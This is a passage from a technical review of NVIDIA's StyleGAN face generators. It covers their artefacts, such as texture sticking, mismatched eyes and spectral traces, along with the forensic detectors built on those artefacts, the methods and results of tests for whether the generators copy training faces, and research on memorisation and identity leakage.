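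The team added path length regularization because path length seemed to reflect errors of shape that FID did not capture. Two generators trained on cats had the same FID, 8.53, but path lengths of 924 and 387, and the one with the shorter path length more often produced animals shaped like cats. The object-recognition network behind FID probably relies more on texture than on shape. The team suggested that poor images have long paths because training squeezes broken images into small regions of W, where the picture changes quickly.

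FID fell by 1.56 points in total, of which the new architecture accounted for 1.03 and the larger networks for 0.47. Enlarging the original StyleGAN's networks without the other changes lowered FID only to 3.98. Demodulation removed the most conspicuous flaw but improved FID by just 0.01, so a model can have a low FID even when most of its images contain a visible defect.

### Fine detail stuck to the pixel grid

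StyleGAN2 faces still looked wrong in motion. As a head moved, facial hair and skin texture stayed at the same pixels while the face slid underneath. Karras and colleagues showed this "texture sticking" by taking a short vertical strip of pixels from each frame and laying the strips side by side. Moving hairs should produce a changing pattern, but the hairs in StyleGAN2's faces produced horizontal streaks. The generator's coarse features mostly controlled whether fine details appeared, but not their exact positions.

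The detail could stick because the layers had access to information about absolute position. The image borders and the noise inputs supply some of it, and aliasing supplies more. Aliasing occurs when a pattern too fine for a grid shows up as a coarser one. Eight samples can represent at most four cycles of a wave, so a wave with five cycles looks like one with three. In a generator, aliasing has two sources. One is enlarging a feature map, which leaves a faint imprint of the old pixel grid. Together, the imprints from all the scales are enough to reconstruct a pixel's coordinates. The other is shrinking negative values in each layer, which creates sharp corners with more detail than the grid can hold. Training amplifies even slight aliasing into textures fixed to the screen.

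For StyleGAN3, the team treated each feature map as samples from a continuous surface and required every layer to be equivariant. This means that shifting the input by any fraction of a pixel and then applying the layer must give the same result as applying the layer and then shifting. They redesigned the generator in several steps:

1. They replaced the fixed 4×4 starting block with smooth waves, which can move to any position, and removed the noise inputs.
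2. They extended every feature map 10 pixels beyond the image, so that the borders no longer indicated position.
3. They used much stronger filters to remove the imprint of the old grid during enlargement.
4. They doubled the resolution before shrinking negative values, filtered out the excess detail, and then returned to the original resolution.
5. They lowered the limit on fine detail in all but the highest-resolution layers.

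StyleGAN3-T handles shifts, and StyleGAN3-R uses 1×1 convolutions and circular filters to handle rotations as well. The team tested shifts by moving the generator's starting waves and comparing the output with a shifted copy of the original image. On FFHQ, a StyleGAN2 adapted for this test scored 13.58 decibels and StyleGAN3-T scored 61.21. The typical error per pixel fell from about 21% of the full brightness range to less than 0.1%. In a smaller test, putting the noise inputs back lowered the score from 63.01 to 24.46.

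The difference again barely showed in FID. On FFHQ, the score was 2.70 for StyleGAN2, 2.79 for StyleGAN3-T and 3.07 for StyleGAN3-R, while on a less tightly aligned version of the dataset both StyleGAN3 generators did slightly better than StyleGAN2. StyleGAN3-T took 42% longer to train than StyleGAN2, and StyleGAN3-R took about twice as long.

The redesign also seems to have introduced a flaw. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) describes bands in the skin in nearly all of NVIDIA's selected StyleGAN3 samples, but did not find them in StyleGAN2's.

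The teeth still did not move correctly in StyleGAN3, which has no progressive growing and almost no aliasing, so progressive growing was at most part of the cause. Karras and colleagues suspected that the discriminator, which they had not redesigned, favoured images with the front teeth at certain pixel positions. FFHQ's alignment would encourage this, because it puts most mouths in nearly the same place.

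### Eyes, ears and backgrounds that disagree

*Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020), an overview of image forensics, describes eyes of different colours, an earring on only one side, and mismatched ears, but does not count these errors. *Where Do Deep Fakes Look?* (2021) attributes asymmetric eyes to the lack of any explicit control linking the two eyes. Adding measures of symmetry improved its detector, though its main tests used fake videos rather than StyleGAN portraits.

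In *Exposing GAN-synthesized Faces Using Landmark Locations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2019) measured the arrangement of the whole face. They located 68 points, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, on 100,000 Progressive GAN faces and more than 200,000 CelebA photographs. After aligning the faces, they trained a classifier on the coordinates alone. It reached an AUROC of 94.13%, which means it would rank a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random photograph about 94% of the time.

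This result is striking because it relies on only 136 numbers and no pixels, but the comparison has a weakness. Progressive GAN was trained on the re-cropped photographs of CelebA-HQ, while the real faces came from the original CelebA. Some of the difference may therefore come from the datasets, and a comparison with CelebA-HQ would have been fairer.

Reflections in the eyes allow a more physical test. In a typical portrait, both eyes face the same distant lights, so the bright spots on the two corneas should have nearly the same shape. Hu, Li and Lyu (2020), in *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, laid the spots from one eye over those from the other and measured how much they overlapped. FFHQ photographs scored clearly higher than StyleGAN2 faces, whose eyes often differed in the number, shape or position of the spots. The researchers plotted the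 scores but gave no accuracy figure. The method fails when the eyes show no reflections, and it can wrongly flag a photograph taken with a lamp close to the face.

Pupils should be circles, or ellipses when seen at an angle. In *Eyes Tell All*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021) fitted an ellipse to each pupil and measured how well the two outlines matched within four pixels of the edge. This measure alone distinguished 1,600 FFHQ photographs from 1,600 StyleGAN2 faces with an AUROC of 0.91. They used only images in which their software could find the pupils, and eye disease or a partly covered eye can cause false alarms. They also showed irregular pupils from Progressive GAN and StyleGAN3, but only as individual examples.

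Hu and colleagues also noticed errors in StyleGAN2's hair and backgrounds but did not measure them. A background is harder to score because it has no expected shape to compare it with.

Because the training photographs are aligned, most generated faces have their eyes in the same place, and some researchers have used this to find fake profile pictures on Twitter. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) found that this eye-position test flags too many real photographs and misses generated faces that someone has cropped or moved. Among images that the test would miss, its researchers judged 303 to be definitely or very likely generated.

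### Traces in the frequency spectrum

Generated images also contain statistical traces that people cannot see. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image classifier on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from 20 Progressive GANs, each trained on a different kind of object or scene. They blurred or compressed some training images so that the classifier would not depend on fragile details.

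They then tested the detector on images from generators that had not been used to train it. They measured average precision, which is how well a detector ranks fakes above photographs (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). The detector scored 99.6 on StyleGAN and 99.1 on StyleGAN2. The StyleGAN2 images showed cars, cats, churches and horses, not faces.

To look for the cause, the team removed the coarse content from about 2,000 images per generator and averaged their frequency spectra, which show how strongly patterns of each fineness and direction appear in an image. The spectra for most generators contained regular dots or lines, which may result from aliasing. Progressive GAN's contained relatively few, so a detector trained on its images probably used other traces as well. In most of the datasets, the detector's scores had little relation to how good the pictures looked.

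These traces depend on the architecture too. Karras and colleagues found that the average spectrum of StyleGAN3's faces closely matched that of FFHQ.

These scores are weak evidence of how well detection works on current generators, which are mostly diffusion models. Wang and colleagues expected their detector to work on later generators if they used similar building blocks, but even in 2019 it did worse on less similar ones. The same version scored 84.5 on BigGAN, a large GAN for many kinds of object, and 70.5 on a network that enlarges photographs. In *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020), Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring tested detectors on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar datasets and processed images, and concluded that the detectors were not yet robust enough for practical use.

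### Which parts of the design were necessary

R3GAN, a simplified network by Huang and colleagues, achieved a better FID than StyleGAN2 without weight demodulation or path length regularisation. This result helps distinguish what a good face generator needs from what NVIDIA added to repair earlier design choices. R3GAN's recall on FFHQ was also higher, 0.49 against 0.43, so its better FID did not come from dropping variety.

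Some principles had to stay because training often failed if there was no penalty on the discriminator's slope, if the learning rate was too high, if the updates used momentum (carrying part of each update into the next), or if the networks contained normalisation layers. Smooth resizing and a suitable treatment of negative values mattered less for stability but improved the images. The slope penalty also needed strengthening, because in a small test on stacked digits, training diverged when the penalty applied only to real images, as in StyleGAN, and became stable when it also applied to fakes.

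Other parts were useful only in combination. The summed colour images that helped StyleGAN2 replace progressive growing made R3GAN slightly worse, raising its FID from 9.95 to 10.17. Residual connections had mostly harmed StyleGAN2's generator, but a different version of them helped R3GAN's. R3GAN uses neither the normalisation that caused the droplets nor the demodulation that replaced it, and instead keeps its signals under control by starting certain weights at zero or at a small size.

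R3GAN provides less evidence about the errors themselves because Huang and colleagues tested faces only up to 256×256 and did not measure pupils, reflections or movement. They also resized feature maps with a simple filter of the kind that Karras and colleagues had found to leak positional information, so texture sticking may well remain.

### A patchwork of parts or removable flaws

Yang and colleagues compared Progressive GAN to someone playing Fukuwarai, a Japanese game in which a blindfolded player places paper eyes, a nose and a mouth on a blank face. In this comparison, the generator makes convincing parts, but nothing constrains how they fit together. Hu and colleagues similarly blamed a lack of understanding of facial anatomy, and Guo and colleagues a lack of physiological constraints. Mismatched reflections in the eyes are the best evidence for this reading, because each eye can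 look perfect alone and the error is visible only when the two are compared.

A generator can evidently learn relations within a face, such as matching eye colours, without an explicit constraint. None of the redesigns added any knowledge of anatomy, yet *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022), a survey, reports that StyleGAN2 largely corrected an earlier fault in which eye reflections were missing or looked like plain white blobs. Hu and colleagues also credited StyleGAN2 with eliminating the asymmetric faces and mismatched eye colours of its predecessor.

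StyleGAN3 is a stronger case because it learned from the same photographs as StyleGAN2, with the same kind of discriminator. Once its layers could no longer rely on pixel positions, some of its feature maps formed coordinate systems that attach detail to the surface of the face. This suggests that the photographs and training method could teach a network how detail moves with a head, even though StyleGAN2's textures stuck to fixed positions in the image.

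Irregular pupils fit neither explanation well. In the patchwork account, the parts are good but badly arranged, whereas an irregular pupil is an error within one small part. Irregular pupils also appear in examples from all three generations of NVIDIA's design, so the redesigns have not removed them. A more likely explanation is that a pupil covers so few pixels that its exact outline has little effect on the discriminator's score.

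The generator does more than assemble a face from separate parts, because otherwise it could hardly produce the roughly consistent views from which Pan and colleagues recovered the shape of a head. Assembly from parts is a more plausible description of how it handles details that must match across a distance, such as reflections and earrings. The networks have learned what each of these details looks like more reliably than how one depends on the other.

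## Tests for copied training faces

The networks might have copied details such as pupils and earrings from particular training photographs, or even reproduced a whole photograph of a real person. Several groups have looked for such copying, and none found Progressive GAN or StyleGAN2 reproducing whole training photographs. However, their tests rule out some kinds of copying much better than others.

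### What counts as a copy

Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a woman in a green hat in front of a brick wall. An exact copy would match it almost pixel for pixel. A mirrored version would count too, because NVIDIA's researchers also trained on flipped photographs. A near copy would show the same woman, hat and wall with small changes, such as warmer colours or a few displaced strands of hair. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "reconstructive memory" for pictures that match a training image in content but not in their pixels.

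A stitched-together copy would combine one person's eyes with another's mouth and a third's hair. This kind of copy is harder to define. Any realistic nose resembles some real nose, so a feature counts as copied only if the resemblance is closer than chance would produce.

The generator could also make a new photograph of the woman, bareheaded and seen from the side. Her friends would recognise her even if no part of the image matched a training photograph. Detecting this kind of identity leakage requires face recognition, but most tests for copying compare images instead of identities.

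### Why FID cannot settle the question

A generator that reproduced its training set would get an almost perfect FID. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, measured this advantage on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 pictures of animals and vehicles. They scored both a trained GAN and the training set itself, treating the latter as the output of a generator that had memorised it.

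| Measure (lower is better) | Trained GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|
| FID against training images | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against held-out images | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| Newly trained discriminator, held-out images | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Comparing generated images with held-out images, which were not used in training, does not solve the problem of detecting copies, because the training set is a good sample of the same population. Copying even a small part of it can be enough to score well. On 32×32 photographs of many kinds of object, 1,024 memorised images got a better FID than a trained GAN.

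Gulrajani and colleagues attribute this to the number of images a measure needs. If 100 images are enough to estimate a score, a generator that has memorised 10,000 will almost certainly score well. A random draw of 100 from those 10,000 contains no repeats about 60% of the time, and then it looks just like 100 new images.

For the last row of the table, they trained a new discriminator on millions of images from the generator. In such a large sample, memorised pictures recur often enough for the discriminator to recognise them. The GAN scored better on this test, but the measure may favour GANs because it resembles their training objective, and the researchers did not apply it to faces.

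People do exploit FID's weakness. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) describes a competition for image generators in which almost all the disqualified entries were designed to memorise the training set. Across all entries, FID and the distance to the nearest training image had a correlation above 0.95. The correlation alone does not prove that the better generators copied, since badly distorted images also lie far from any photograph.

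### Nearest neighbours in the training set

In a more direct check, the Progressive GAN paper shows the closest photographs in CelebA-HQ beneath each of some generated faces. Karras and colleagues measured closeness with activations from five layers of VGG, an object-recognition network whose layers respond to patterns of different sizes. They compared only a crop of each face so that a similar background would not count as a match.

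They reported no distances and set no threshold, so readers have to compare the faces by eye. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* that such figures had become a standard way to suggest that a generator had not memorised its data, but considered the figures insufficient.

Their search by pixel distance found photographs with a similar pose, but one of their objections was that it could miss a mirrored copy. For example, a row of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 80 and 90 has a squared distance of 20,000 from its mirror image, but only 5,000 from a plain grey row of 50s. VGG's features are more abstract than pixels, but they still record where things are, so a search that uses them could also miss a flipped copy unless it included mirrored photographs.

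However, the crop hides copied hats, hair and backgrounds. A figure can also show only a few faces. If one generated face in 100 were a copy, a random selection of ten would contain no copies about 90% of the time.

Without a baseline, it is also hard to say how similar a generated face must be to a training face to count as a copy. Even a new photograph of a stranger will have some fairly similar neighbours in a set of 30,000 aligned portraits.

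### Smooth changes between faces

Another informal check is to move through the latent space and watch how the picture changes. For a video released with Progressive GAN, Karras and colleagues drew a random latent code for every frame, at 60 frames per second. They blurred the codes over time with a bell curve whose standard deviation was 45 frames, or three-quarters of a second, and rescaled each to a fixed length. The resulting path moves gradually from face to face.

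If a generator had only stored separate photographs, interpolating between two faces would hold one picture for a while, then jump or cross-fade to the next. Smooth changes through believable faces are therefore good evidence against a simple lookup table.

Smooth interpolations between generated faces are weaker evidence against occasional copying than against widespread copying. The generator could reproduce a training photograph at one point on the path and invent plausible faces on either side of it, and viewers could not tell which was which. Perceptual path length measures smoothness, but it cannot detect such a copy either.

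### Latent recovery

Webster and colleagues reversed the nearest-neighbour search by starting from a real photograph and looking for the closest picture the generator could make. If the generator had memorised its training photographs, it should reproduce them more closely than photographs that were not in the training set.

The test needs held-out faces from the same source, so the team trained its own networks on the first 26,000 images of CelebA-HQ and kept the rest for comparison. It then works like this:

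1. For a photograph $y$, search for the latent code whose image has the smallest squared pixel difference from it:

$$z^*(y) = \arg\min_z \|G(z)-y\|^2$$

2. Repeat this for many training photographs and many held-out ones, and take the median error of each group.
3. Compute the gap between the medians as a share of the held-out median:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{held-out}} - \text{median}_{\text{training}}}{\text{median}_{\text{held-out}}}$$

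4. Compare the two whole distributions of errors with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest difference between the groups in the share of errors below any given value. If 60% of training photographs and 50% of held-out ones have errors below 0.03, for example, the difference at that point is 10 percentage points.

The team counted a p-value below 1% as evidence of overfitting. It tested three GANs and, as controls, networks whose training explicitly rewarded reproducing photographs. Generative latent optimisation (GLO) assigns each training photograph a fixed random code and trains the generator to turn the code into the photograph, without a discriminator. The autoencoder GAN has a discriminator and an encoder, which compresses each photograph into a code that the generator must turn back into the photograph.

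| Network | Training faces | Training error | Held-out error | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 26,000 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| Mescheder's GAN | 26,000 | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 0.7% | 0.46 |
| DCGAN | 26,000 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 1.8% | 0.94 |
| GLO | 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 97.0% | about 0 |
| GLO | 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | 75.9% | about 0 |
| GLO | 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 17.5% | 2×10⁻¹⁸ |
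| GLO | 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 3.7% | 0.21 |
| Autoencoder GAN | 8,192 | 0.0742 | 0.0884 | 16.1% | 3×10⁻²⁷ |
| Autoencoder GAN | 26,000 | 0.0996 | 0.1010 | 1.9% | 0.13 |

None of the three GANs showed detectable overfitting. For Progressive GAN, a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise about 22% of the time if training and held-out errors had the same distribution. The test clearly detected memorisation in the controls with up to 8,192 faces, including some that was hard to spot by eye. It also detected memorisation at 4,096 faces in CycleGAN, which translates between two sets of images. FID did not reveal GLO's memorisation.

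The evidence is weakest for GLO with 26,000 faces, which passes the test almost exactly as Progressive GAN does, although it was trained only to reproduce those faces. The network may have had too many photographs to memorise and had to learn features that also suit new ones, or the test may be less able to detect memorisation at this size. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it includes no network that demonstrably memorised 26,000 faces and failed the test.

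A very flexible generator can also pass, because the test measures the difference between two errors and a network that can draw almost anything will reproduce both groups well. GLO seems to be partly like this, since the 26,000-face version reproduced slightly warped photographs about as closely as undistorted ones. The GANs reproduced warped photographs less closely. Progressive GAN's median error rose from 0.0331 for training photographs to 0.0465 for warped ones.

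Rare copies could also go undetected. With 1,800 photographs in each group, for example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov difference would have to exceed about 5.4 percentage points to give a p-value below 1%. If a generator had memorised 2% of its training set, the difference would usually stay below that limit, and the median would barely change.

Webster and colleagues tested for one form of stitching. They repeated the Progressive GAN search, matching only the eyes or only the mouth, and got p-values of 0.055 for eyes and 0.69 for mouths. Neither falls below their threshold, though the result for eyes is less reassuring. They did not run this test on hair, ears or backgrounds.

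They also tried to restore damaged training photographs with a full-size Progressive GAN. They masked part of a photograph, or shrank it by a factor of 64, and searched for a code whose image matched what remained. The generator restored the pose but gave the person a different identity. These are only a few examples, but a generator with a stored copy would have had a good chance of returning the original.

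The method depends on the search succeeding. For Progressive GAN, 97% of searches on training faces and 96% on held-out faces ended with a plausible match. For Mescheder's GAN, the rates were 68% and 67% at first, and about 98% after ten restarts per photograph. For a Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, the search could not recover even images the network had generated, so the team left such networks out of the analysis.

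A generator that passes the test can still reveal something specific. Mescheder's GAN, trained on pictures of towers, produced a recognisable Eiffel Tower. This is more like a new photograph of a known person than a copied picture.

### Comparing generated faces with fresh photographs

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, use held-out photographs as the baseline that a plain nearest-neighbour search lacks. They measure the distance from each held-out photograph and each generated image to its nearest training image. If the generator has learned the population, its images should be about as far from the training set as the held-out photographs are. If they are systematically closer, the researchers call it data-copying.

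Say four held-out photographs lie at distances 4, 5, 7 and 9 from the training set, and four generated images at 1, 2, 3 and 6. Ranking all eight from nearest to farthest puts the generated images in places 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to $R = 12$. With $m$ generated and $n$ held-out images, the test computes

$$U = R - \frac{m(m+1)}{2}, \qquad Z = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

Here $U = 12 - 10 = 2$, so the generated image is farther from the training set than the held-out one in 2 of the 16 pairs. Without copying, we would expect 8. The formula gives $Z = (2-8)/\sqrt{12} \approx -1.73$, which is weak evidence from so few images, and the approximation behind $Z$ is only reliable with more than 20 images in each group. If the same proportion held with 40 in each group, $Z$ would be about −5.8, far too low to be chance.

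If a generator copies some kinds of image and does badly on others, the short and long distances can cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training images into cells of similar pictures, compute $Z$ in each cell, and average the results, weighting each cell by its share of the held-out images. In one network trained on handwritten digits, one cell scored −8.54 and another +3.30. Two equally common cells scoring −6 and +6 would still average to 0, so the individual cells need checking too.

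The 2020 paper reports no result of this test for faces. The researchers used artificial data, handwritten digits and BigGAN's pictures of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. BigGAN's images were closer to the training set than held-out photographs were, except when truncation was nearly off. But each of these categories had only 50 held-out photographs, enough for just three cells. The test is harder to apply to NVIDIA's own FFHQ networks, because NVIDIA trained them on all 70,000 photographs and left none for comparison.

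Later work by Stein and colleagues also casts doubt on what the score measures. They calculated it for generators trained on CIFAR-10, then replaced the training images with test images that the generators could not have memorised. The scores hardly changed. Stein and colleagues suspected that the score responds mainly to lost variety, since a generator that favours typical pictures produces images close to any collection of real ones. BigGAN's result fits this explanation, because truncation makes its images more typical.

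*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) gives an example in which a generator copies in many small regions, but the effect averages out over the whole dataset. Grouping similar images into cells can reveal some such copying, but misses it when the cells don't match the shape of the regions where it occurs.

### Projecting photographs into StyleGAN2

In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, NVIDIA's researchers ran a search like Webster's, but to tell whether a given picture came from a particular generator. They checked whether some code in W reproduces the picture.

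Each search began at the average W code with random noise inputs and adjusted both over 1,000 steps. Random disturbances were added to the code early on so that the search would explore more of W. A penalty on visible patterns in the noise inputs kept the search from storing parts of the target picture there. The search stayed out of the extended space W+, where a face generator can reproduce even cats and cars.

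The search reproduced StyleGAN2's own images almost perfectly, but its matches for photographs from the training set had clear differences, as the researchers had expected. The test was less useful for the original StyleGAN, because the search often found only a rough match for that network's own images, with different backgrounds.

For StyleGAN2, a failed search for a code that reproduces a training photograph is evidence that the generator can't produce an exact copy. The search reliably finds a code when one exists, so it would probably have succeeded if the generator could produce the photograph. A failed search is much weaker evidence for the original StyleGAN, where the search may miss a code that exists.

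The researchers did not compare training photographs with held-out ones, so the experiment cannot show whether StyleGAN2 matches training faces slightly more closely than unseen ones. A search could also miss a copy confined to a tiny region of W, though random codes would seldom fall there. A face that combines styles from two codes may have no single W code.

### How much copying could remain

The largest direct search, by Stein and colleagues, covers later face generators. They produced 100,000 images from each of nine networks trained on FFHQ at 256×256, including StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN2 designed to work with less data. They measured the pixel distance between each image and the training photographs, and adjusted it for how close the image lies to its other near neighbours. This adjustment keeps plain pictures, which are close to many photographs, from being mistaken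 for copies.

They found no conclusive evidence of exact copying in any of the nine. The same method found copies from most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10, so it can detect them. If one StyleGAN2-ADA face in 10,000 had been an exact copy, the sample would have contained about ten copies. The team also found near copies among pictures of bedrooms and general objects, but reported none among faces.

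Together with the recovery experiments, this makes wholesale copying very unlikely for networks trained on tens of thousands of faces, but the conclusion doesn't extend to smaller datasets. Webster's Progressive GAN recovered its own images with a median error of 0.0178, about half the 0.0331 for its training photographs. If it could reproduce most of those photographs exactly, the two errors should have been similar. The original StyleGAN has the least evidence against copying, although it was trained on the same photographs as StyleGAN2 with a similar method.

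The tests are much less able to detect partial copies than whole ones. If a StyleGAN2 face had the hair from one training photograph, the earrings from another and a new mouth, its pixels would differ too much from either photograph for Stein's search to flag it, and the researchers acknowledged that their study was not designed to find this kind of "copy-paste". Projection would not expose it, because the generator need not be able to reproduce either whole photograph. Karras's face crop would exclude much of the hair, and Webster's tests on parts of the face covered only eyes and mouths and used a different network.

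A near copy could also go undetected if it were rare and its colours or lighting had changed too much for a pixel comparison to match it to the original. Finding one would require comparing a very large number of generated faces with the training photographs and their mirror images, using a method that ignores such changes.

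## When training faces leak, and why generators otherwise generalise

NVIDIA's networks seem to rarely copy training faces, although the generator's ideal solution is to reproduce its training set exactly. If its images differ from the photographs in any way, a powerful enough discriminator can tell them apart. Trained networks usually stop well short of this solution, but a very small dataset, or many photographs of one person, can bring them closer to it.

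### Why copying is hard to learn

In 2018, Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow, in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, looked for the reason in the latent codes. A generator trains on a finite number of codes and then receives new ones. To copy reliably, it must turn nearly every code into one of the training photographs. But its output changes smoothly with the code, so some codes between those for one photograph and those for another produce neither. Training has to shrink these in-between regions to almost nothing, which takes many training codes.

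Suppose a generator has learned to turn each of $m_{\text{latent}}$ random codes into a copy of one of $m_{\text{data}}$ photographs. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that a standard kind of guarantee cannot bound the generator's failure rate on new codes below an amount proportional to $m_{\text{data}}/m_{\text{latent}}$, so the number of codes must grow with the number of photographs to guarantee reliable copying. They argued that learning to make realistic images has no such requirement, because far more outputs count as a success. A particular network might still copy after training on fewer codes, since the proof limits only what theory can guarantee.

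They also trained a small GAN on seven regularly spaced points, using a fixed set of codes of a different size each time. The generator always learned to output the seven points for the codes in the set. When the set was small, new codes produced a single blob covering all seven points. With a larger set, the blob became a ring, and new codes produced just the seven points only when the set had about 50,000 codes.

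From this, the researchers estimated that their toy network needed about 5,000 codes per point, and that copying a dataset of 50,000 images might take 100 million codes or more. StyleGAN's training went through FFHQ about 350 times. If the generator received as many codes as the discriminator received photographs, it had only about 350 codes per photograph, far below 5,000. The toy network is a poor guide to the exact number needed for portraits, but the comparison shows how a long training run could still be too short for copying.

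By the same reasoning, longer training should produce more copying. Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, reached a similar conclusion for a simplified GAN whose training adjusts a probability density directly instead of a generator network. This model generalised well if training stopped early, but inevitably copied its training data in the long run. Theory has not settled the matter for realistic networks, and *Statistical Mechanics of Min-Max Problems* (2024) still lists the effect of the amount of training data on GANs as unresolved.

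### Copying and the size of the training set

Feng, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *When do GANs replicate?*, got GANs to copy training images by training them normally on fewer images. They trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on random subsets of 200 to 8,000 CelebA faces, and on pictures of flowers and bedrooms, all at 128×128. They generated 1,024 images from each network and found the nearest training image to each by pixel distance. They counted an image as a copy if the distance was below a threshold that agreed with human judgement. This test is strict and can miss copies whose colours have shifted.

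With the smallest training sets, the networks produced almost exact copies. In the supplement to *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), 89.75% of BigGAN's images and 63.08% of StyleGAN2's counted as copies when the networks were trained on 1,000 flower pictures. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the threshold was looser than in the main experiments. Copying became rarer as the training sets grew, and it was close to zero when BigGAN was trained on the larger face subsets.

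Feng and colleagues related the share of copies, $P$, to the complexity of the dataset. They measured complexity by intrinsic dimensionality, $\mu$, an estimate of how many independent ways the images vary. It was 11.9 for 200 faces and 23.3 for 8,000. They fitted

$$P = a^{\,b\mu - c}$$

with $a$ slightly below 1, so copying declines exponentially as complexity rises. They describe the decline with dataset size as exponential too, but their own formulas give something slower. The number of images $n$ grows exponentially with $\mu$, and substituting one formula into the other gives $P \propto n^{-k}$ for some positive $k$. Each doubling of the dataset then divides the copying rate by the same factor. If $k$ were 2, twice as many photographs would mean a quarter as many copies.

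The number of images alone does not determine the risk. Both GANs produced copies even when trained on the whole of MNIST, a large collection of handwritten digits. Its complexity is 12.7, close to that of a set of 200 faces. Some of these apparent copies may be coincidences, since a new digit can easily resemble one of the thousands in the training set.

Image quality did not always improve as copying declined. Feng and colleagues expected quality to be high when a network copied, to fall when the dataset was too large to copy but still too small to learn from, and then to rise again. Paid workers' ratings followed this pattern in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. For StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the ratings showed only the final rise, so the networks trained on few faces made poor images as well as copying.

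### Discriminators that overfit

A small dataset also harms the discriminator. For the 2020 paper *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of FFHQ at 256×256. At first, the discriminator's scores for photographs and fakes overlapped. Then they drifted apart, and the discriminator began to score photographs held out of training more like fakes, a clear sign that it had overfitted. FID began to worsen at about the time the overlap disappeared. This happened sooner with smaller subsets.

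The overfitted discriminator mostly gave the generator poor feedback here, though in principle it could have led it to the training photographs. Its gradients came to depend on only a few features, so the generator could make nonsensical images. Training on 5,000 photographs gave an FID of 49.68, measured against all 70,000 in FFHQ. A generator that faithfully reproduced those 5,000 would have scored far better, because they are a random sample of the full set. The discriminator's overfitting therefore seems to disrupt training before the generator learns to reproduce the photographs.

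The team's remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), applies random alterations such as shifts, rotations and colour changes to both photographs and fakes before the discriminator scores them. Normally, a generator trained on altered images learns to produce the alterations. To prevent this, ADA skips each alteration some of the time. Suppose it turns 80% of the images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, chosen at random. Upright faces then make up 20% plus a quarter of 80%, or 40%, and each other orientation makes up 20%. The generator can match these proportions only by producing upright faces. In tests, alterations rarely leaked into the generated images if their probability $p$ stayed below 0.8.

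ADA sets $p$ during training, using the average sign of the discriminator's scores for photographs:

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

An $r_t$ of 0 indicates no overfitting and 1 indicates complete overfitting. The target is 0.6, which means that 80% of photographs get a positive score and 20% a negative one. The program raises $p$ when $r_t$ is above the target and lowers $p$ when $r_t$ is below it.

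| FFHQ photographs | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 10,000 | 30.74 | 8.13 |
| 30,000 | 12.31 | 5.46 |
| 70,000 | 5.28 | 4.30 |
| 140,000 (with mirrored copies) | 3.71 | 3.81 |

With ADA, 10,000 photographs gave a better FID than 30,000 without it. With 140,000 photographs, ADA no longer helped. These scores show that ADA stabilises training, but FID does not measure whether it also reduces copying. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (2022) takes a more direct approach, rejecting near copies during training. This reduced copying, in many cases without making the images worse.

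### Recognising people instead of photographs

A generator can reveal who was in its training set without copying any photograph. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists*, tested for this with what they call an identity membership attack. The attacker has a list of people and wants to know which of them appear in the training set, but has none of the training photographs and no access to the discriminator. The attack works like this:

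1. Train a face-recognition network on other photographs of everyone on the list.
2. Generate twice as many faces as there are people on the list, and have the network match each face to one of them.
3. Count the matches for each person. If the matches were spread evenly, everyone would get two.
4. Flag the people with more matches than a threshold. The stricter of the two thresholds tested was 20, ten times the even share.

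The researchers used two face-recognition datasets, VGGFace2, which lists 8,631 people, and CASIA-WebFace, which lists 1,292. They trained StyleGANs on photographs of some of these people, using the same number for each person. The table shows the VGGFace2 results at the stricter threshold, with counts of people calculated from the published rates.

| People in training set | Photographs | People flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Precision of random guessing |
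|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 69 | 17 | 24.6% | 0.35% |
| 58 | 20,000 | 74 | 30 | 40.5% | 0.67% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 59 | 41 | 69.5% | 1.29% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 49 | 37 | 75.5% | 2.55% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 28 | 12 | 42.9% | 5.10% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 21 | 3 | 14.3% | 10.2% |

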